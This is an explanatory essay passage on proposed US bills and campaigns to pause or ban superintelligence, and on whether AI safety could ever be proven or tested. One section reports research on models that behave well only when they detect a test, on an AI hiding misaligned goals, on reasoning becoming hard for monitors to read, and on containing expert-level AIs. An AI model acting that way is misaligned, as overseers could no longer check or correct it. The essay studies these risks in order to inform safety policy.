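The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns about the dangers of superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which part he considered excessive. Three weeks earlier he had called for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race, so he may have wanted such a deal first.

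The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposed the whole bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called it a profound mistake to ban advances in AI, because better systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. He considered many of the worst risks speculative and wanted safety research to proceed alongside more capable AI. He also warned that China would not stop just because the United States did, so Americans would lose their lead and the risks would remain.

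Castro treats the bill as a ban on all future advances. This is unfair to the permanent ban, which would let companies keep improving AI up to the limit set by the definition. It describes the pause better, since the pause would stop the next generation of leading models while it lasted.

His point about China has the opposite weakness. Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, American companies could probably stop for several months and still be ahead, but they would eventually lose their lead under a ban with no end date unless China accepted one too. Sanders and Casar would presumably reply that nobody gains from being first to build a machine that nobody can control. That answers the worry about losing the race but not Castro's claim that the risks would remain, because a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would endanger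 Americans too.

On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder one in the House, the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Common Dreams. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

### Companies that would pause if others did

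Sanders's press release quotes promises from three AI companies to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments to stop development. Sanders said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

Their leaders have also discussed a pause that would bind their competitors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of ..." to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collected these statements in March. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders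 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on the day the bill appeared, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

These offers commit a company to little, because no executive can arrange for every rival to stop. They are still useful to PauseAI, because its proposed treaty would create the situation Hassabis described. Casar was less sympathetic to the condition that rivals stop too. He told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set voluntary limits, based on how much risk they were willing to take, "is not how this works in any other industry".

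MIRI's researchers want governments to build an "off switch", which is a version of the option to pause, though MIRI would prefer an immediate halt. A company's promise to stop when things become dangerous is weaker than either, because the company itself would decide when that was.

Xi Jinping was visiting Washington the week the bill was unveiled, and Sanders repeated his call for Trump to agree a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

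### After the November elections

The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Congress has not passed the bill, so it will lapse when the current Congress ends, and Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

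Sanders is still asking for both the pause and the ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that after the elections he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

He also said Americans had sent "an unmistakable message" by passing 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centre development. The votes show clear opposition to data centres, but many people oppose them because of noise, water use or electricity bills, and would not necessarily vote to ban superintelligence permanently.

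## Whether safety could ever be shown well enough to lift a ban

Unlike the ban in the Sanders bill, the halts that PauseAI and FLI want could end, but only after somebody had shown that superintelligence would be safe. MIRI's draft treaty suggests a similar test. The groups disagree about whether anybody could ever pass it. StopAI thinks that nobody could, even in principle. According to a plan published in July 2026, people probably could, after a decade or so of slow, careful work. MIRI's leaders also think it is possible, but not for people at their present level of ability.

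The groups don't all mean the same thing by "shown". Showing that something is safe can mean a mathematical proof or, as in vaccine testing, a large number of trials with very few failures. It can also mean a safety case, which the owner of an offshore oil platform in Britain has to write. This is an argument that the platform is safe enough to run in its location, with evidence for every step, so that the regulator's experts can look for a step that fails. PauseAI's phrase "provably safe" suggests a proof, while FLI's "broad scientific consensus" is closer to experts judging a safety case.

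### Proof, and the case that there can't be one

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that AI can be controlled, agrees with StopAI that a ban should be permanent. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced it gets and even if somebody hacks it. He concluded, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety".

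His best technical support is a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect safety checker could tell whether any program would ever do harm. You could then take any program, discard its output, and add one harmful instruction that runs when the program finishes. The combined program would do harm if and only if the original stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

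The theorem is beyond doubt, but it rules out only a checker that works on every program. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. Engineers have proved, for example, that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and conclude that developers should assemble an AI from operations already proved to be aligned, and make sure that it always halts, rather than build it first and check it afterwards. Nobody has built anything like a modern chatbot this way.

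Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that an AGI would not stay the way its makers built it. People can in principle check one fixed system at one moment, but if the system rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, to the property of staying safe. Having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because an AI capable of auditing an AGI would also be an AGI and would need its own auditor. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* made a similar point in 2016 about an endless chain of verifiers. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing, and classes all such systems as narrow.

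Much of that conclusion comes from the definition. An AI with fixed weights that could do any office job would be an AGI by FLI's definition but narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's. The new theorem is also about self-modifying systems in general, as Rice's was about programs in general. Engineers could still design a particular AI that accepts a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof that the new version is safe. It would have to reject many useful changes that nobody could prove harmless, which Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts as a loss of generality, but governments could lift a ban for a somewhat less general system. The chain of auditors can also end sooner than the argument allows, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a short program that people understand completely can do the checking.

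Deciding what to prove is harder, as Meindertsma found when he tried to define "provably safe". In 2024 researchers including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world, state precisely what the AI must not do in it, and then prove, in a way anyone could check, that the AI won't do it. The proof would apply to the model, which could be wrong. For instance, proofs about software usually assume that memory chips keep what the program stores in them, but attackers can change the contents of some chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. To define "harm", the model would also have to include people, who are much harder to describe than memory chips. The approach looks more promising for an AI that runs a power grid than for a superintelligence that could do almost anything.

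Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning against concluding from these difficulties that safe AI is impossible. That conclusion covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also noticed that people use "impossible" both for things a proof rules out and for things they can't see any way to do. Rice's theorem shows that a universal checker is impossible in the first sense. Yampolskiy set out to show the same of safe superintelligence but has not, and his case is mostly that nobody can see how to build one.

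Another weakness of his demand for complete safety is that a world without superintelligence is not completely safe either. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the July 2026 plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the longer people delay AI, the longer they are exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. He thinks a delay of decades would be worth these risks, but a delay of centuries would not. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could accept his reasoning and still choose a permanent ban.

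### Three million trials

Even if nobody can prove that a system is safe, developers can test it, and a simple statistical rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate if it never fails a test. Suppose an AI has an unknown probability p of failing each task. Its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

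After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the AI fails less than once in a hundred tasks. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, they need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The trials also have to be independent, so three million variations on the same few situations would not count. Even a rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because an AI that did a billion tasks a day could fail a thousand times each day.

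This is expensive but possible for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't work for a failure that would kill everyone. If the true failure rate is one in a million, three million real trials have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, so a test long enough to detect the danger would probably cause the failure. The testers would have to use simulations, or tasks in which a failure does little damage, and assume that the AI would behave the same way when a failure could kill everyone.

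*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption is false. If one AI always follows its makers' rules and another follows them only when it detects signs of a test, both will produce the same results in any test the second AI can recognize. More tests of the same kind will never tell them apart. The second AI could behave this way without scheming, if it has learned habits that fit tests better than real use.

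Santos-Grueiro also built an example by training a small version of Meta's Llama model to behave well whenever the prompt contained an explicit sign of a test. The model complied perfectly with those prompts, but its behaviour changed when other prompts only implied a test. Because the training was deliberate, the experiment is evidence that ordinary methods can produce such a model, but not that companies often do so by accident. Santos-Grueiro still regards tests as useful for finding faults and for setting limits on how a system behaves in the conditions tested.

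Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the July 2026 plan, worries that an AI could cause this problem deliberately. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that a clever AI with the wrong goals might realise that it had them and hide this until it no longer needed to. Engineers would then get no warning from the ordinary process of finding and fixing errors.

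### Looking inside

Santos-Grueiro proposes using evidence other than behaviour, most obviously from inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights and internal activity mean. If they could completely explain how a model decides what to do, they could see whether it was only pretending to be safe, and testers would no longer have to rely on its good behaviour.

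Two leading interpretability teams have given up on fully explaining neural networks soon. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make direct progress on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had once aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This proved difficult, and the team now prefers work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors that rely on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

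Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Monitors can read it, which makes it an easier kind of evidence to use, but this evidence is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So more capable models may be harder to check than the ones they replace.

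Yampolskiy could reasonably cite all this, but Kokotajlo would answer that the companies are racing, and that a slower world could choose designs that are easier to read. AIs that think in a private code instead of written words might be five times as efficient, which makes them hard to resist in a race. With several more years, developers could accept the lower efficiency and keep the written reasoning. They could also clean up training data, which now includes some exercises that have no honest solution and so reward models for cheating. If he is right, slow progress on verification in 2026 is weak evidence about what researchers could do after a pause.

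### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others, set out how they would use the extra time. It is a detailed scenario for Plan A, the rival to MIRI's draft treaty. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down and make AI research public, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios, in *First look*, that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year.

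The plan demands different evidence at different levels of ability. In the early 2030s, countries let AI approach the level of the best human experts and then stop it there. According to Alexander, the safety case for these systems depends mainly on containment. They run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do, and attackers constantly test the defences. Nobody needs to show that the AIs are aligned, only that they can't get out. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

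Kokotajlo described the next steps to 80,000 Hours:

1. Researchers experiment with the training and look inside the models until they have expert-level AIs that are honest in ordinary conditions, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
2. Companies put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, thinking perhaps a hundred times as fast as people.
3. The AIs help design new systems, possibly not neural networks at all, whose good behaviour people can prove.

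He accepts that full proof may be impossible. In that case people might rely on a "chain of trust", in which an AI they trust deeply designs a better one, which designs the next. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is strongest here, because trusting the first system doesn't prove that the tenth will be safe.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable in this way, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15 per cent even if the world adopts Plan A, which he compares to Russian roulette. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety, which no honest regulator could give while the risk of disaster was anywhere near that high. Some of the 15 per cent, however, presumably comes from the agreement breaking down or leaders making mistakes, not from the final decision to build superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved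 when the decade ends, countries can extend the pause. Alexander would wait until 2100 if necessary.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an essay at the end of November 2026, he wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that his company would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that many years of slowdown would be necessary, and that nobody was within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, had called a one-year delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. None of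 these people has a method that would settle the disagreement, so they mostly disagree about how hard an unsolved problem will turn out to be.

### Who could recognise a solution

Kokotajlo partly agrees with MIRI. He told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he would turn to AI for help, whereas MIRI's leaders would turn to smarter people.

He reports that MIRI's people expect Plan A to fail early, before anyone has trustworthy expert-level AIs, because officials will approve designs that only seem aligned. Containment is supposed to make this mistake survivable, since an AI that can't escape may do useful work even if its goals are slightly wrong. But Kokotajlo limits his claim for containment to tasks where a human expert could judge the right answer, and alignment research may not be such a task. If an AI produced a theory of alignment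 with a subtle flaw, deliberate or not, somebody would have to find it.

If MIRI's leaders are right that people can't reliably tell a real solution from a mistaken one, Plan A has no sound way to get from contained AIs to trusted ones. But if checking a solution is much easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs, Plan A could work and nobody would need to wait for a more intelligent generation. Researchers could learn something about this now by giving people AI-written alignment research with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. This would be fairly safe with today's models, although a far more capable system's errors might be harder to spot.

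### Who would certify a consensus

FLI does not say who would declare a consensus, how many scientists must agree, or what they must agree about. If every expert agreed that a project had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that would be a scientific consensus, but not one that superintelligence "will be done safely". A usable condition needs a number for the share of experts who must agree and another for the level of risk they must agree on.

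The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the nearest model, since it reports separately how much scientists agree and how likely they think something is. But governments acted before the panel was certain. In 1990 it thought scientists were unlikely to detect man-made warming unequivocally for a decade or more, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. The panel did not call human influence on the climate "unequivocal" until 2021. Similarly, in September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the chemicals they suspected of destroying the ozone layer, just before scientists announced the measurements that tied those chemicals to the hole over Antarctica.

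These precedents give little help with lifting a ban. In both cases governments acted on partial agreement to restrict something, and sceptical scientists could not hold them up. Under FLI's rule, a minority of sceptics could keep the ban in place, as FLI intends given the harm a mistake would do. But how long the ban lasted would depend on how large a minority counts as breaking a "broad" consensus. The climate panel took 31 years from its first report to call human influence on warming "unequivocal", and it had a century of temperature records to study, whereas scientists judging superintelligence would have no examples of it.

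Bengio already chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain. It sets out the evidence and the disagreements among experts without recommending policies. A similar body could judge whether safety had been shown, provided its members could see how the companies train their models. Kokotajlo wants everything public except the weights, partly so that academics and rival companies can look for mistakes. He thinks auditors working in private would be much better than nothing, but that companies or governments might corrupt them.

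Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others check, so no single body certifies safety. Countries also build new data centres that their rivals can destroy. A government that thought another country was about to build an unsafe superintelligence, or a safe one that served only that country, could destroy that country's data centres. In practice, superintelligence would go ahead only if the major powers were all convinced enough to leave each other's data centres alone. This test is more concrete than FLI's, but it measures what governments believe, and they could all be wrong.

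Within a single country, the decision would probably fall to a regulator. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland supports this power but thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, officials can't avoid judgement calls that others will dispute. He would still rather have the government make these calls than the companies.

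## The charge that a conditional pause is a permanent ban in disguise

There is no agreed way to show that a superintelligence would be safe, so critics of PauseAI and FLI conclude that a ban lasting until someone does so is really a permanent ban. Some suspect that campaigners want superintelligence never to be built and say "not yet" because it wins more support. Others think the campaigners are sincere but have set conditions that nobody could meet. Still others expect governments to keep a temporary ban long after the reasons for it have gone.

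### Matthew Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the Peter Barnett who works at MIRI), gave the fullest version in 2023, in a debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* later summarised. He didn't accuse anyone of lying. He worried that people who wanted a short pause would get a very long one. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions with no predictable end that hold back advanced AI for at least ten years longer than an unregulated market would. He put the chance of this at between 10 and 50 per cent. His reasoning went roughly like this:

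1. Governments could reach an indefinite pause by several routes. They could write one into law, they could keep extending a short one, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, or they could regulate so strictly that nobody ever qualified to build.
2. A short pause would tend to continue by default. An AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, so no known method could strictly prove it safe. Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps centuries.
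3. Other people would want to keep the ban for their own reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, and could take over a campaign that began with safety.
4. Waiting would itself make the ban harder to lift. Chips and training methods would go on improving, so companies could make a sudden leap once it ended. Governments would see this coming and put off the day.

Barnett thought the downsides of an indefinite pause would grow with its length while the benefits shrank, because each extra year of safety research would add less than the one before. He argued that countries would probably need something like a world government with intrusive policing to keep the ban for more than a few decades. He expected the resulting distrust and corruption to outlast the ban, and pointed out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after communism ended. A commenter on *Deconfusing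 pauses*, another essay about AI moratoria, thought an indefinite ban would require either stopping science in general or monitoring every computer, and called both existential catastrophes.

People alive today would also miss out on cures for ageing and disease, and on wealth that Barnett thought might be several orders of magnitude greater per person. The usual reply is Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument that even a delay of millions of years would be worth accepting for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Barnett answered that this treats people alive now as replaceable and assumes that our distant descendants would build a civilisation as good as the one we would build. He found that assumption strange in people who think human values are too fragile for engineers to put safely into an AI.

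Finally, if a world government kept the ban for centuries, its citizens might come to think of a world without advanced AI as natural and never lift the ban. Barnett didn't consider this very plausible.

Much of Barnett's argument depends on his second step, which assumes that governments would demand strict proof. If they accepted strong evidence instead, as they do for drugs, the ban would not continue by default in the same way. His first step also fits poorly with his own preferences. He saw strict regulation as one route to an indefinite ban, but he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful AI. That danger is smaller with a deployment licence, because companies could still do research.

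### Scott Alexander on the 2023 debate

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was. Alexander reported that nobody would defend a simple six-month halt, although many of them had signed FLI's letter asking for one. Some preferred a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, which would last only as long as the leading countries could safely give up their lead. Others wanted to pause until governments had set up a regulator, to stop altogether, or not to pause at all.

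Barnett's charge barely applies to the surgical pause, which would end once competitors caught up, but it applies much better to the regulatory pause. Alexander agreed that regulators are usually too cautious and prevent good things as well as bad ones, but he wasn't sure this was a fault with AI. Someone who fears that AI will destroy the world might reasonably accept a regulator as obstructive as San Francisco's housing authorities.

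He was sceptical about the police state. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't obey them, and voters who would support a ban on AI would object once it applied to their laptops and gaming computers. So he expected a pause to collapse before it became permanent. When he tried an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI for 2040, the most drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070.

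But the housing example made him less confident. He thought that people a century ago would have said only a hypercompetent police state could stop Californians from building houses, and California has come close without one. Barnett replied by email that the US Supreme Court approved zoning in 1926, and that opponents at the time feared just this result. He also saw an important difference, which is that a city can ban houses whatever other places do, while a ban on AI fails if someone can train it in Switzerland. Alexander was still struck by how easily governments stop things just by making them annoying. His own reasoning about the technology led him to doubt that this could produce an AI pause lasting decades, but the history of regulation made him say "maybe".

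Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but he thought that without AI, humanity was more likely than not to die out or fall into steep decline within a century. He therefore wanted any pause to be short and carefully designed.

David Manheim, who had proposed the regulatory pause, said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still didn't believe that governments would keep a rule after everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. He is probably right, but some experts may always disagree that a rule on superintelligence has become irrelevant.

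Other critics expected a pause to end too soon. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that the world would probably never manage a global pause, and that the system for enforcing one would make permanent tyranny more likely. She also predicted that the debate over when to lift the pause would become a culture war with little connection to safety research, and that progress in countries outside the pause would force it to end. A pause that leaves some countries out may well end early, while one enforced everywhere may never end. Either is a reason to hesitate, but the same pause can't do both, so a critic who thinks one outcome likely has to think the other less likely.

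### What critics said in 2025 and 2026

The charge returned in October 2025, when FLI published its Statement. Sriram Krishnan, who was advising the White House on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to the blog thezvi. A reader of that blog argued that no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever had both scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support, so the Statement's conditions looked like an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever".

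It isn't safe to infer from the difficulty of the conditions that a group secretly wants a permanent ban. A bank may refuse a loan until the applicant finds a guarantor and privately doubt that the applicant ever will, but it isn't lying if it would lend the money once the guarantor appeared.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, surprised FLI's supporters by saying he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the promise to wait for evidence of safety because he couldn't see how safety research would proceed under a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined FLI adding that clause to placate people like Ball. If he was right, FLI included the condition partly to win support, which is the closest thing to evidence of insincerity in this exchange. But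 Kokotajlo was guessing about FLI's reasons, and FLI could have meant the condition even if it was a compromise.

Ball explained his objections in a debate with Max Tegmark of FLI, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He thought that nobody could learn whether superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do the research needed to lift it, and Ball feared that this group would become a monopoly or a global cartel of governments.

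Ball also expected interest groups to use the power to approve models as a "cudgel" against change. He didn't want a law asking the nine Supreme Court justices to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he thought they would always decide that it wouldn't. But a panel with union representatives, asked whether a model might harm the economy, could block a useful system because some people would lose their jobs.

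Ball's last example was the US drug regulator, the FDA. The trials it requires measure average results across large groups of patients, which made sense when doctors thought a disease was the same in everyone. Cancers now look so varied that many patients need individual treatment, but the firms that run large trials have an interest in keeping them. Ball thought that rules written for AI today would preserve today's mistakes in the same way.

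The argument about interest groups is more effective against FLI's demand for public support than against its demand for scientific consensus, because voters can withhold support for any reason. Tegmark agreed that signatories had very different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that superintelligence would threaten national security if people lost control of it. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Some religious leaders disliked the idea of atheists building a new god. A convincing demonstration of control might satisfy Mullen but would do little to satisfy the others.

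In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom described how people who all want superintelligence eventually might still never build it. He compared them to a swimmer who wants to be in the water but, because it is cold, always prefers to go in a minute later. It could also happen without anyone being inconsistent. Each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and after those decades a new generation would have the same preference. Rival developers would normally end the delay, but a single international body with wide discretion would have no rivals.

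Bostrom therefore thought the kind of pause matters a great deal. A company that uses its lead to be careful has to stop waiting when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if a mass movement that stigmatised superintelligence had brought it about. He thought an international prohibition was the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere else. PauseAI wants a mass movement to bring about an international prohibition, which combines both features that worried him. MIRI's draft treaty leaves the decision to the United States and China without any binding test, which is close to the wide discretion he had in mind. Bostrom describes how a ban might become permanent but doesn't estimate how often that would happen, which requires looking at what governments did with earlier bans.

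### Stating the conditions in advance

PauseAI answers Bostrom directly in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It accepts that concern about AI could go too far and make all AI development taboo or illegal. The world would then lose AI's benefits and might suffer other disasters that AI could have prevented. To avoid this, PauseAI proposes saying clearly, in advance, when development should resume, and banning only the largest general models.

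This is a sensible answer to the fear that a ban will become permanent, because a government that had promised to lift it after a particular result would at least have to explain why it hadn't. But PauseAI gives two tests on the same page: a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, and the arrival of provably safe AI. Anyone who wanted to keep the ban could insist on the second, stricter test, which Mowshowitz doesn't think a superintelligence can ever pass.

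A campaigner's promise also doesn't bind a legislature. PauseAI warns its supporters to expect a compromise that differs from its proposal, and it most fears a pause that is too weak. Politicians could just as easily drop the clause about ending the pause. ControlAI went from a plan with a twenty-year minimum to a British bill with no end date and no end condition, without politicians having to negotiate the change.

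A law could guard against this by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. The date in the AI Futures Project's plan is 2040, according to Axios. With an expiry date, supporters of the ban would have to persuade legislators to renew it, instead of opponents having to persuade them to repeal it.

PauseAI opposes a pause with a fixed end date. It worries that many less careful companies would catch up with the leaders during the pause and then be free to build whatever they liked. It thinks a pause that lasts until safety is shown would avoid this. There is a trade-off, because a ban that can't accidentally become permanent could end before anyone has solved the problem.

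PauseAI also describes two ways forward that would make little sense if it secretly wanted to stop all progress. The agency could approve some larger training runs if their safety were assured, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems. If nobody could make enough progress on alignment, people could try to raise their own intelligence with other technologies. This second option is much like MIRI's plan, though PauseAI treats it as a last resort.

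### If nobody can ever meet the condition

Many campaigners accept that the pause might never end and do not see this as an objection. Elmore wrote to Alexander after the 2023 debate that the people asking for a pause mostly wanted a long one, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might pass effective regulations. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the pause would be a period "during which we don't die". Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* asked what would happen if real solutions never came, and took the possibility as a reason to pause.

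If the condition is a good one, a pause that never ends is justified, just as a law against lead in baby food is justified even though it permanently bans some recipes. But this holds only if every system that fails the test is too dangerous to build, and a demand for strict proof of safety would ground every airliner too. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told the writer that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the exact bar would depend on how the technology developed. Critics can fairly ask PauseAI where it would set the bar.

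Bostrom shows how far apart the answers could be. Suppose people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 years by keeping their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If it kills everyone with probability x, their expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 per cent.

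That compares building now with never building. If safety research reduces the risk, it may be better to wait. In Bostrom's model, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the roughly 2 per cent chance of dying of something else in that year. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch by his formula is after about nine years. The risk would still be about 19 per cent then, which falls short of the guarantee of safety PauseAI asks for.

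Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out, and he says the calculation doesn't by itself support any policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper accelerationist and the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives much weight to future people, or who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, will want a risk far below 19 per cent and will wait much longer, for reasons that are not a pretext for a permanent ban.

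### Who has to prove what

Belrose argued that the burden of proof lies with people who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. Tegmark, in his debate with Ball, drew the opposite conclusion from the most dangerous technologies. He said that a company that makes medicines or aircraft has to convince independent experts that its product is safe enough before selling it. He gave nuclear power as an example of a good standard, saying that a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building.

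Ball replied that these regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. The aviation authority checks that the metal in turbine blades meets a technical standard and that their manufacturer has someone in charge of managing risk, but it doesn't demand proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list of parts to check for a system that can do almost anything.

Tegmark is right that putting the burden of proof on the builder is normal and doesn't turn a licence into a ban. But drug companies regularly pass the FDA's test. If a regulator set a test that nobody had ever passed or knew how to pass, builders would reasonably call it a ban, at least for now. The dispute is therefore mostly about what standard builders should have to meet.

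Tegmark's position on this was more flexible than the Statement's. He told Ball that he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. A regulator could at least try to judge that case, and the requirement doesn't involve public consent. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. If governments adopted what Tegmark described, the charge of a disguised permanent ban would be much weaker, though he would also have given up half of what FLI asked for.

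### The opposite charge

People who want a permanent ban make the opposite complaint, that asking for a pause concedes that superintelligence can be made safe, and perhaps that it should be built once it is. Yampolskiy says that a pause is not enough. Stop AI's proposal doesn't attack the word "pause", but it calls AI safety "an illusion", and its test of regulators' beliefs would exclude anyone who expects scientists to meet PauseAI's first condition some day.

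PauseAI deleted "temporary" from its statement because its own supporters had raised a milder version of this charge. Signatories of FLI's Statement disagree about whether it calls for a temporary pause or a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that it was not a call for a temporary pause but an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, who had held off from supporting earlier calls for a pause, described it as a call for a pause in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*. The difference would matter a great deal if scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe.

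The word "pause" suggests that something will start again, but PauseAI has repeatedly said that it might not. Setting a condition for building something also doesn't imply that people should build it, just as a city can set safety rules for a casino without wanting one. The complaint fits MIRI better, since its leaders openly hope that humanity will eventually build superintelligence.

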